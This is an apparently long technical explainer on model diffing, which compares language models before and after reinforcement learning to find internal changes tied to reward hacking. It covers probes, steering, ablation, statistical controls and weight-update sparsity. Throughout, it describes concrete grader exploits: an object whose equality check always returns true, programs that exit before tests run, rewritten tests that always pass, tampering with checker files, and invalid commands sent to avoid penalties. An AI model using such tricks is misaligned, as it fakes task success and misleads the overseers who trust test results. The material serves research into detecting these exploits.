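# Comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning to find exploit-related changes

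## What a comparison of two checkpoints looks for

Model diffing is the comparison of two related neural networks, usually an earlier and a later version of one language model, to find what training changed inside. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes model diffing as a search for structures that only one model has, or that both have but use differently.

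Researchers compare a model before reinforcement learning with the same model after it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well, and in programming and mathematics the scorer is usually another program. Scoring programs have flaws that a model can learn to exploit for a high score. Researchers might expect such a model to represent the scorer more prominently internally, including that tests exist, what they check, and perhaps that it is being evaluated. Whether they find this, and whether it would explain the cheating, depends a lot on what "more prominently" means.

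### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions. Chat tuning then trains it on example conversations, and often on human judgements of which answers are better, until it replies as an assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

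Developers repeat and reorder these stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL without any chat tuning beforehand, and its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It trained the second, DeepSeek-R1, on example conversations, then with RL, then on more examples, then with RL again.

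A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this process. The DeepSeek team kept three between the base model and the finished R1, and the score on the AIME rose from 59.0% at the checkpoint before the first RL stage to 74.0% at the one after it. Some developers save checkpoints far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint about every five hours.

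Most of the experiments on exploits use one RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning with checkable rewards. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the grader gives answer *i* a reward *rᵢ*. The method then computes an "advantage" for each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

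*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. It also limits how far a single update can move the model. If 4 of 16 answers pass and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

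### Reward hacking

The formula includes the reward but nothing about how the answer earned it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a model under GRPO training is asked to sort a list. At training step 20, the model's program calls Python's built-in sorting function. By step 40, the program returns an object of a custom class whose equality method always returns "true". When the test compares that object with the correct list, Python runs the equality method, so the test passes even though the program hasn't sorted anything.

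Reward hacking, also called an exploit, means getting a high score from a flawed grader without doing the intended task. Beigi and colleagues use two graders. The proxy grader is the flawed one, and it supplies the training reward. The gold grader is stricter, measures real success, and plays no part in training. They classify a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 with the proxy grader and under 0.1 with the gold grader. Other experiments rely on a judge to read the code. Under the coding rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), any way of passing the tests without solving the task counts as a hack.

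GRPO can strongly favour exploits when honest answers fail. If one answer in 16 passes by an exploit and the others fail, its advantage is about +3.9. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) created this situation by making the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that correct programs fail. Two exploits still pass. A program can exit before any test runs, or it can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. The prompt hints at both exploits because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. By the end of training, the runs that learned to exploit did so on nearly every problem. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version in which these exploits don't work. Comparing an exploit-rewarding run with a robust-grader run that differs only in whether the grader can be exploited lets researchers separate the effects of learning to exploit from those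 of RL in general.

Exploits also appear in commercial training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model sent a tool an invalid command. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

### Activations, features and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. That vector is an activation: for the word "tests" in a programming prompt, layer 20 might produce a list of 5,000 numbers. The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In symbols, for layer ℓ,

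*h*ℓ = *h*ℓ₋₁ + (what the attention part adds) + (what the feed-forward part adds)

where attention moves information between tokens and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. An early layer might add the information that "bank" means a riverbank in this sentence, for instance, and a later layer use it to predict "water".

Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space of vectors, and how far an activation extends along a direction measures how much of the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the mean activation on texts with the concept and subtract the mean on texts without it. For example, a refusal direction is the mean activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the mean on similar prompts that it answers.

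That method requires choosing a concept in advance. A feature, by contrast, is one direction in a large dictionary that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activations without labels. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), one feature has an activation of about 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on the statement that it is in Paris. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for structures that also influence behaviour, so a readable meaning alone does not make a dictionary entry a feature in their sense.

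A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. The probe's developers took the difference between the model's activations on a "yes" and a "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This difference gave a single direction that separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance), although the developers had used no examples of the trigger to find that direction.

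Reading a property from a model is weaker evidence than changing the property and watching the output. Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations, *h* + α*v*, with α setting the strength. When Dumas and colleagues steered a chat model with features related to refusal, it declined to explain how to make cheese. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

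*h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

One could ablate the refusal direction, for example, and see whether the model still turns down a harmful request.

Each of these tools can mislead. A probe may detect a property that the model computes but never uses. If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may still normally use that direction, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering may change several features at once, so a change in behaviour does not by itself identify the mechanism.

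### Why compare two models

Researchers could apply all of this to the trained model alone, but the usual argument for comparing it with an earlier checkpoint is that the comparison is less work. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reason that pretraining establishes a model's general knowledge and basic mechanisms. Fine-tuning (any later training of the weights) takes far less compute, so they expect its changes to be limited. They also expect problems to arise during fine-tuning, and say that RL on long tasks could reward exploits and deception.

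Outputs alone may not reveal such changes. In the sorting example of Beigi and colleagues, the programs at steps 40 and 140 use the same exploit, but the reasoning the model writes beforehand is quite different. At step 40 it describes the trick as a way of ensuring equality, while at step 140 it writes that the program does not solve the problem and will pass anyway. *Diff Mining* (2026) makes the general point that simple evaluations may not cover everything that fine-tuning does to a model.

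The compute argument was very strong for the first reasoning models. *How well does RL scale* estimates that their total training compute was about 1.01 times that of the base model. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes a second argument, based on information. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model roughly 3 bits to learn from, while in RL with pass-or-fail grading, an entire 10,000-token answer gives it at most one bit. Both figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and graders that give partial credit raise the limit for RL. A small amount of information can still change behaviour a lot, because learning that an exploit works takes very little information and can alter what a model does on every programming task.

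The assumption that RL is a small final step after pretraining has since weakened. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the compute behind the company's Composer 2.5 model went into further training and RL on top of an existing open model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for the best division of a compute budget, in which RL's share grows from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. GRPO has an optional penalty that discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, but many implementations switch it off, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

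The argument still seems sound for controlled experiments on exploits. Jose and Stastny's standard run had 24 steps of four problems each, compared with 10,400 steps of 32 problems each for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Researchers studying a long commercial run can keep the difference small by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, if the developer has saved them and gives access.

### Four meanings of "more prominent"

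Researchers who have checkpoints from before and after a training run that rewarded exploits may ask whether a grader representation has become more prominent. A grader representation is a feature or direction that encodes who or what will score the output, and how. "More prominent" could mean that the representation is new, that it is active on more inputs, that it is more strongly active on the same input, or that it has more effect on the output.

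The most striking of these claims, that a representation is new, is also the easiest to get wrong. Dumas and colleagues compared a base model with its chat-tuned version, using a standard method that identified thousands of features as unique to the chat model. Most of them were in both models, at different strengths. Barez and colleagues add that a direction can rotate during fine-tuning, which makes an old representation look new. RL may also create little that is new. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that reasoning models mostly learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has. If so, a diff should mainly find old representations active in more places.

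The number of those places depends on the text. If a model writes more about tests after RL, a feature for tests will be active more often on its transcripts, even if the feature responds to any given sentence exactly as before. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by showing every checkpoint the same problems with the same candidate solutions.

The four can differ completely. In an invented example, researchers run both checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, 200 of which are programming tasks with tests. They track a direction that encodes "an automated test will score this".

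| Meaning | Measurement | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Accuracy of a probe for the property | 95% | 95% |
| Active on more inputs | Prompts on which the direction is active | 200 | 200 |
| Active more strongly | Mean length along the direction on those 200 | 5 | 5 |
| More effect on the output | Exploit rate on those 200, intact and then with the direction ablated | 2%, then 2% | 60%, then 10% |

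Only the effect has grown. The later layers now use information that was already present before RL, so a researcher who looked only at activations along this direction would report that RL had not changed it. The opposite case is just as possible. The mean length could triple to 15 while ablation leaves the exploit rate at 60%. The representation would then be stronger, but the exploits would not depend on it, perhaps because the model now produces the trick whenever a prompt has the form of a programming task.

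Even the bottom row needs some care, because the model hardly ever exploits before RL. Ablation then has almost nothing to reduce, so an exploit rate that stays at 2% is poor evidence that the direction had no influence. Steering is the better test at that checkpoint. If adding a fixed amount along the direction leaves the exploit rate at 2% before RL, but raises it well above 60% on the same prompts after RL, the case that the direction's effect has grown is much stronger.

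## Choosing the models, the inputs and the controls

In that invented example, both checkpoints came from one training run and processed the same 1,000 prompts. Researchers have to choose the models and the text, and a poor choice can produce a difference unrelated to exploits.

### Which two checkpoints to compare

A public base model and the finished model a developer trained from it are the easiest pair to obtain, but they are the least informative about exploits because every training step in between contributes to the difference. For DeepSeek-R1, those steps include two rounds of training on examples and two rounds of RL. The finished model follows the chat format, writes longer answers and solves more problems, so a feature that distinguishes it from the base model could come from any of these changes.

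Comparing an early and a late snapshot of one RL run avoids differences in chat format, provided the run starts from a model that already uses that format. Skill, answer length and exploits still change together. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12 as exploits became dominant. A comparison of step 100 with step 200 would therefore mix changes from solving fewer problems with changes from starting to cheat.

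The choice of snapshots also matters, because exploits need not increase steadily. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to overwrite the function that tests their code. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed, and then they went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that always pass. A researcher who looked only at step 20 would therefore think that training had made the models honest, and would miss the exploit visible at step 200.

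For questions about exploits, the best pair is an exploit-rewarding run and a robust-grader run from the same starting checkpoint. Wu and Tang kept three models: the starting model, a robust-grader model trained without write access to the tests, and an exploit-rewarding model trained with it. The two trained models had the same chat format, problems and number of training steps, but they differ a lot in skill. When Wu and Tang tested the 4-billion-parameter model Phi-4-mini without write access, the robust-grader version solved 15.2% of a set of programming problems and the exploit-rewarding version solved 1.2%. A feature for "this program is correct" could easily differ between them because of this gap alone. Beigi and colleagues add a run with random rewards, which helps to show how training changes a model regardless of what is rewarded.

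The starting checkpoint may already contain exploits. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 because later ones had usually been through RL and might have learned exploits there. Exploits can also enter before RL. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train eight models on an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either find the answer or tamper with the files that check it. Only two learned to tamper. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained tampering, and repeated the RL. Several now learned to tamper, and one did so on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. A researcher who used the fine-tuned model as the "before" checkpoint would miss the stage that introduced the exploit.

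### The same text or each model's own answers

The next decision is what text to give the two models, because activations depend on the text as well as on the model. One option is to use each model's own answers, which contain the exploits, as Wu and Tang do when they score the answers a model writes at each training step. But differences in activations that come from the text can then be mistaken for changes in the model.

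Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.80 on sentences about tests and 0.10 on all other sentences, in both checkpoints. Before training, 10% of the model's sentences are about tests, so the feature's average over the model's answers is 0.17. After training, 40% are about tests, and the average more than doubles to 0.38.

Running the old model on the new model's answers separates the two effects. If *A*(model, text) is the average activation, then

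*A*(new, new text) − *A*(old, old text) = [*A*(new, new text) − *A*(old, new text)] + [*A*(old, new text) − *A*(old, old text)]

The first bracket measures the change in the model, and the second measures the change in the text. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 0.21.

Length causes a similar problem when researchers record a feature's highest activation anywhere in an answer, because a longer answer gives the feature more chances to activate. A feature that activates at random on one token in 1,000 will activate at least once in 39% of 500-token answers and in 78% of 1,500-token answers.

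Fixed text avoids these problems. Beigi and colleagues use a fixed set of candidate solutions. Some pass both graders, some pass the proxy grader but only part of the gold grader, some are exploits, and some fail. Each prompt ends with a question about the candidate, and they record the activation at the last token, before the model begins its reply.

It is better to measure activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, than while it writes its solution. Once a model has written a class whose equality method always returns "true", its activations on the following tokens will contain information about that class, as would those of any competent model reading the same code. A probe that detects "exploit" at that point may only be detecting what the model has just written.

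One of the method's questions asks whether a "limited proxy evaluator" would accept the solution, so the prompt itself mentions the grader. The activations therefore show what a checkpoint can work out about a grader when asked, which may differ from what it represents unprompted while solving a problem. Researchers could instead measure activations at the end of an ordinary programming prompt, but they might then miss a representation that forms partway through a long answer. To catch such a representation, it seems best to have both checkpoints read the same finished transcripts, some from each model.

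Fixed text doesn't help if a direction rotates during training. Beigi and colleagues compute their directions at step 200 and apply them unchanged to earlier checkpoints, so a rotation could be mistaken for learning. Wu and Tang checked for rotation by extracting their directions separately from the starting model and both trained models. The cosine similarity to the starting model's direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.99 in every case. This suggests that rotation wasn't a problem in their models, though they extracted the directions from sentences unrelated to code.

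### Subtracting what both runs have in common

With a starting checkpoint and two runs, researchers can subtract the effect of ordinary RL. In another invented example, a grader feature has these average activations on a fixed set of prompts:

| Run | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-rewarding | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Robust-grader | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The difference of differences is (0.50 − 0.20) − (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.10, so only a third of the 0.30 rise in the exploit-rewarding run is attributable to the exploit. The other 0.20 also appears when the grader is sound, perhaps because any model that practises on tested problems comes to represent tests more strongly. Without the sound-grader run, a researcher would have attributed the whole rise to the exploit.

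The calculation assumes that the robust-grader run shows what would have happened to the other model if exploits had not worked. This is only roughly true because the two models differ in skill. If learning to program well raises the feature, the feature rises more in the robust-grader run for that reason, and 0.10 is an underestimate.

Random variation between runs could also make the result inconclusive. The random seed used in training affects things like the order of the problems and the answers the model tries. Suppose researchers train five models of each kind and get 0.62, 0.41, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.54 with the exploitable grader, and 0.31, 0.52, 0.44, 0.29 and 0.44 with the robust one. The averages are still 0.50 and 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference now runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so there may be no effect. If they had trained only the second model in each list,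 they would have found the feature weaker with the exploitable grader than with the robust one. With this much variation, they would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10.

Real runs do vary this much, at least in when exploits appear. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 RL runs on programming problems and recorded the step at which exploits first made up half of a model's answers. They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times, changing only the seed, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the medians. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% in the most variable set-up. Two models at the same training step may therefore be at very different stages, one exploiting on most problems and the other hardly at all, so it would make sense to compare runs at equal exploit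 rates as well as at equal steps. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, however. Each of their runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours, so the 34 runs in the invented example would take nearly 1,700.

Sparse autoencoder features add further randomness. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored a single autoencoder five times on each of several standard measures, changing only the seed of the measurement. A gap of 0.004 between two single scores is reliable on the steadiest measures, but one of the noisiest requires a gap of 0.083, nearly as large as its average score of 0.094. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders with three seeds each, and on several measures the best-scoring autoencoder was different for each seed. If a feature appears in a comparison that uses one autoencoder, researchers should check that it reappears when they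 retrain the autoencoder.

### Controls for the wrong explanation

A difference that holds up across seeds may still have little to do with graders. Some of the alternatives are fairly easy to test.

Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will disrupt it, and a disrupted model may exploit less because nothing it writes works. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same size. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating their activations within a plane. A plane made of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

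For ablation, a control of equal size must remove the same amount from the activations. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/5,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing, and removing nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. A fairer control is a direction along which the activations have as large a component as they do along the direction being tested.

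Shuffled labels test the procedure that produced the direction. Any two groups of texts have different mean activations, even if the groups are random. Researchers can assign the labels "grader" and "no grader" at random, compute a new direction and repeat the whole analysis. Beigi and colleagues found that accuracy with shuffled labels was close to chance.

Exploits are usually programs that don't solve the problem, so a direction meant to represent the grader may simply encode whether the code works. Beigi and colleagues check this with a direction for plain coding success, which predicts a model's assessments of the grader less well than their grader directions do. Wu and Tang's control directions, for verbosity, formality and code style, separate exploits from other answers with an AUC of 51 to 57, where 50 is chance, compared with 97 for a direction that represents taking shortcuts.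 The gap is large, but Wu and Tang measured it on the models' own answers, in which every exploit rewrites the test function. A simple text search would probably separate those exploits very well too.

#### Picking the largest of thousands

A dictionary may contain 16,384 features. If none of them differs between two checkpoints, about 820 will still appear significant at the 5% level, and the largest difference will be around four standard errors from zero. A researcher who reads the ten features with the largest differences will always find something, and may interpret some of them as being about tests.

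*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found that parts of a dead salmon's brain responded to photographs of people. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper shows that, without this correction, the activations of a language model with random weights correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. It recommends running the full analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism being studied. For exploits, a suitable equivalent would be to compare two robust-grader runs that differ only in their seed. Any "exploit features" found this way are false alarms, and their number indicates how many to expect in the real comparison.

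The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of features. With 16,384 features, this means accepting only *p*-values below about 0.000003, which will miss many real effects. A less strict approach limits the expected proportion of false discoveries. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) made an artificial copy of each of 512 features, with similar correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment of a text. Enkhbayar kept the 129 features that predicted sentiment clearly better than their copies. On average, at most about 13 of these should be false discoveries. Enkhbayar calls the remaining 75% noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because a feature can fail such a test for lack of data. The model was also very small, with 70 million parameters.

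Researchers should also select features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Otherwise the features that happened to score highest on the first set will look stronger than they are.

#### Surface cues

A feature for graders and a feature for the word "assert" would be hard to tell apart on programming prompts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. These figures are probably somewhat high, because they tried several ways of inserting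 the words and counted the strongest effect.

They examined 248 of the features that had passed. A language model proposed what each feature responded to, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning to try to stop it from activating. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down". The standard was strict, and a model could still represent reasoning across many features. But the test is easy to run and would work well for features that seem to represent graders. One could insert "assert" and "test case" into a cooking recipe, then describe an automated examiner without programming terms.

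### A "reasoning" signal that mostly tracked finished answers

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how controls can weaken a promising result. They wanted to find features for good reasoning without labelling anything by hand, so they used the rewards from GRPO training as labels. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public collection, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as the model processed those answers.

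Nagilla and colleagues measured how well the features separated good answers from bad with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight clusters far apart. The score was 0.005 across all the features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually distinguished good answers from bad and mapped those into a plane. Much of that rise was inevitable, because they had chosen the features for how well they separated those same answers.

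They then tested whether the separation was related to reasoning. A simple classifier that used only word and phrase counts, without the model's activations, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers. Three features of an answer's form gave an AUC of 0.70: its length, whether it closed its reasoning section and whether it put a final answer in a box. All of the high-reward answers closed the reasoning section and 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 83% and 69% of the low-reward answers. The high-reward answers were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

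Finally, they tried an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text from the same model. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and its 50 most discriminating features reached only 0.02. The clean clusters appeared only when the autoencoder had been trained on the same answers it was supposed to separate.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether an answer was complete. That is plausible, but their results support the slightly broader conclusion that surface text of some kind, probably including completeness as a large part, is enough to separate the groups. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and the phrases that mark a final answer. All the results come from single runs. The team also did not train an autoencoder by the same recipe on unfiltered answers, a comparison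 that would have isolated the effect of filtering by reward.

Exploits have an even more distinctive form than unfinished answers. A program that exits before any test runs may be three lines long, and no honest solution looks like it. Researchers who compare activations on exploits and honest programs should therefore first check how well a word-based classifier tells the two apart, then match them on length and format as far as possible.

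### Testing for cause

Even a well-controlled difference in activations does not show that the model uses the representation. To test whether it does, researchers take the representation's direction *v* and either add a multiple of it to the activation *h* (steering), *h* + α*v*, or remove the projection of *h* onto it (ablation), *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*. If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Both leave the part of *h* at right angles to *v* unchanged. Beigi and colleagues correctly describe ablation as removing the projection, but their printed formula omits the factor *h*·*v* and so subtracts the same vector from every activation.

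Ablation sets the component along *v* to zero, which may itself be unusual. If activations normally extend about 5 along *v*, the later layers have rarely received a 0, and the model may behave oddly for that reason. Mean-ablation sets the component to its average *m* on neutral text instead, which gives the new activation

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖ − *m*) *v* / ‖*v*‖

For a single feature in a dictionary, researchers do the same with the feature's activation and its own direction.

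Testing thousands of features this way takes a long time, so researchers usually start with those whose activations differ most. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this is a poor guide. In one of their examples, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly affected the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A better guide is the gradient ∇*F*, which measures how the output *F* responds to a tiny change in each part of the activation. If an intervention changes the activation by Δ, its predicted effect is

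average of Δ · ∇*F* over the prompts

Across four models, gradient-based predictions of this kind got the direction of a feature's ablation effect right in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. These experiments measured effects on the probability of a correct answer, and it is an open question whether gradients do as well for a long program containing an exploit. Gradients could still narrow thousands of candidates down to a few dozen for a full test.

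If ablating a grader direction lowers the exploit rate from 60% to 30%, the interpretation depends on what replaces the exploits. If honest solutions rise from 20% to 50%, the model has returned to solving the problems. If failures rise by 30 points instead, the model may still be attempting exploits and getting them wrong. Beigi and colleagues saw something closer to the second case. Ablating their directions together cut exploits by 26 percentage points but increased ordinary failures. Researchers should count attempted exploits as well as successful ones, and check ordinary programming ability on tasks with no grader to exploit.

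If the drop is much larger than with the control directions and the model keeps its ordinary ability, then the exploits on those prompts depend on something represented along the direction. The result does not show what that something is. It could be a belief about what the grader checks, or only a signal that the prompt is a programming task with tests, which triggers an exploit the model has learned as a habit. The result also does not show that the model exploits *in order to* obtain reward, or that RL created the representation, since the starting model may already have had it.

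If the exploit rate doesn't drop, the result is also hard to interpret. Another pathway may compensate for the one that researchers removed, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses. Averages can also hide effects. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), earlier work found that a common type of steering vector pushes behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. An unchanged exploit rate could therefore hide a large fall on some prompts and a large rise on others, which only prompt-by-prompt results would show.

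## Comparing weights and raw activations

Steering and ablation require a direction, but researchers can compare checkpoints without one by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's, or by running both on the same text and subtracting the activations. This takes little compute and shows how much has changed and where, but not what the change means. One popular measurement also depends heavily on the number format of the saved weights.

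### Four measurements

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. If *W*₀ is a matrix before RL and *W*₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the change is Δ*W* = *W*₁ − *W*₀, and its relative size is

‖Δ*W*‖ / ‖*W*₀‖

where ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A second measurement is the share of weights that stay the same, which researchers call the sparsity of the update:

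sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that differ) / (number of weights)

The third is the rank of Δ*W*, the number of independent directions in which the change acts. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of simple terms:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along *v*ᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along *u*ᵢ. The terms are ordered from the largest σᵢ to the smallest, and the rank is the number of nonzero σᵢ.

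These measurements can disagree even for a 2×2 matrix. Suppose *W*₀ has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖*W*₀‖ = 5. Each change below has a relative size of 1%.

| Change to the four weights | Share changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.03 and 0.04 on the diagonal | 50% | 2 |
| Add 0.03 and 0.04 in the top row | 50% | 1 |
| Add 0.025 everywhere | 100% | 1 |

A change can therefore be sparse without being low-rank, or low-rank without being sparse.

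The fourth measurement is the shift in activations. Both checkpoints read the same text, and for each token at a given layer the researcher computes

‖*h*(after) − *h*(before)‖ / ‖*h*(before)‖

and averages the result over the tokens. A value of 0.25 means that the difference is a quarter as long as the original activation.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged despite thousands of training steps. Fine-tuning on example texts left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least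 as well as those from the first runs, and every weight matched to within 0.0001.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, so it may not show which parts of the network a researcher can ignore when diffing models. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps two to three significant digits. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.008, so if training moves a weight from 1 to 1.003, the saved value is still 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that nearly all weights receive a gradient, but changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappear. RL is especially prone to this because it needs small steps to stay stable. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter model before and after weight updates in five RL set-ups. In all five, the sparsity was strong in bfloat16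 and weak in a 32-bit format.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so a stored weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a threshold proportional to the size of each weight. They found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for fine-tuning on examples. RL still changed fewer weights than fine-tuning, but the unchanged shares for RL were lower than Mukherjee and colleagues reported and varied widely.

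Researchers still disagree about the cause of the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training text, because in RL a model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained weights directs the larger changes to particular places and that rounding hides the rest. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. The two accounts seem partly compatible, since familiar text should produce small updates, which are the ones that rounding removes. But the 32-bit results make it hard to maintain that RL leaves most weights untouched.

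For a study of exploits, the location of weight changes is more interesting than their number, but it is still weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up about 58% of those that changed in either, against about 43% expected by chance. When the team rotated some layers' weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same, the overlap in those layers fell to chance, so it must depend on how the weights happen to be arranged. An exploit-rewarding run and a robust-grader run from one checkpoint would probably alter many of the same weights whatever each had learned. Comparing the share of changed weights makes sense only if the runs have the same number format, learning rate and length.

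### Full rank, but perhaps one direction that matters

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had over 99% of the highest possible rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) appears to conflict with this. It reports that the first term of the decomposition carries most of the improvement in reasoning. The test discards all the other terms, enlarges the first until it is as big as the whole update, and adds the result to the original weights:

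*W*₀ + ‖Δ*W*‖ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ

According to the follow-up paper *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasons almost as well as the fully trained one.

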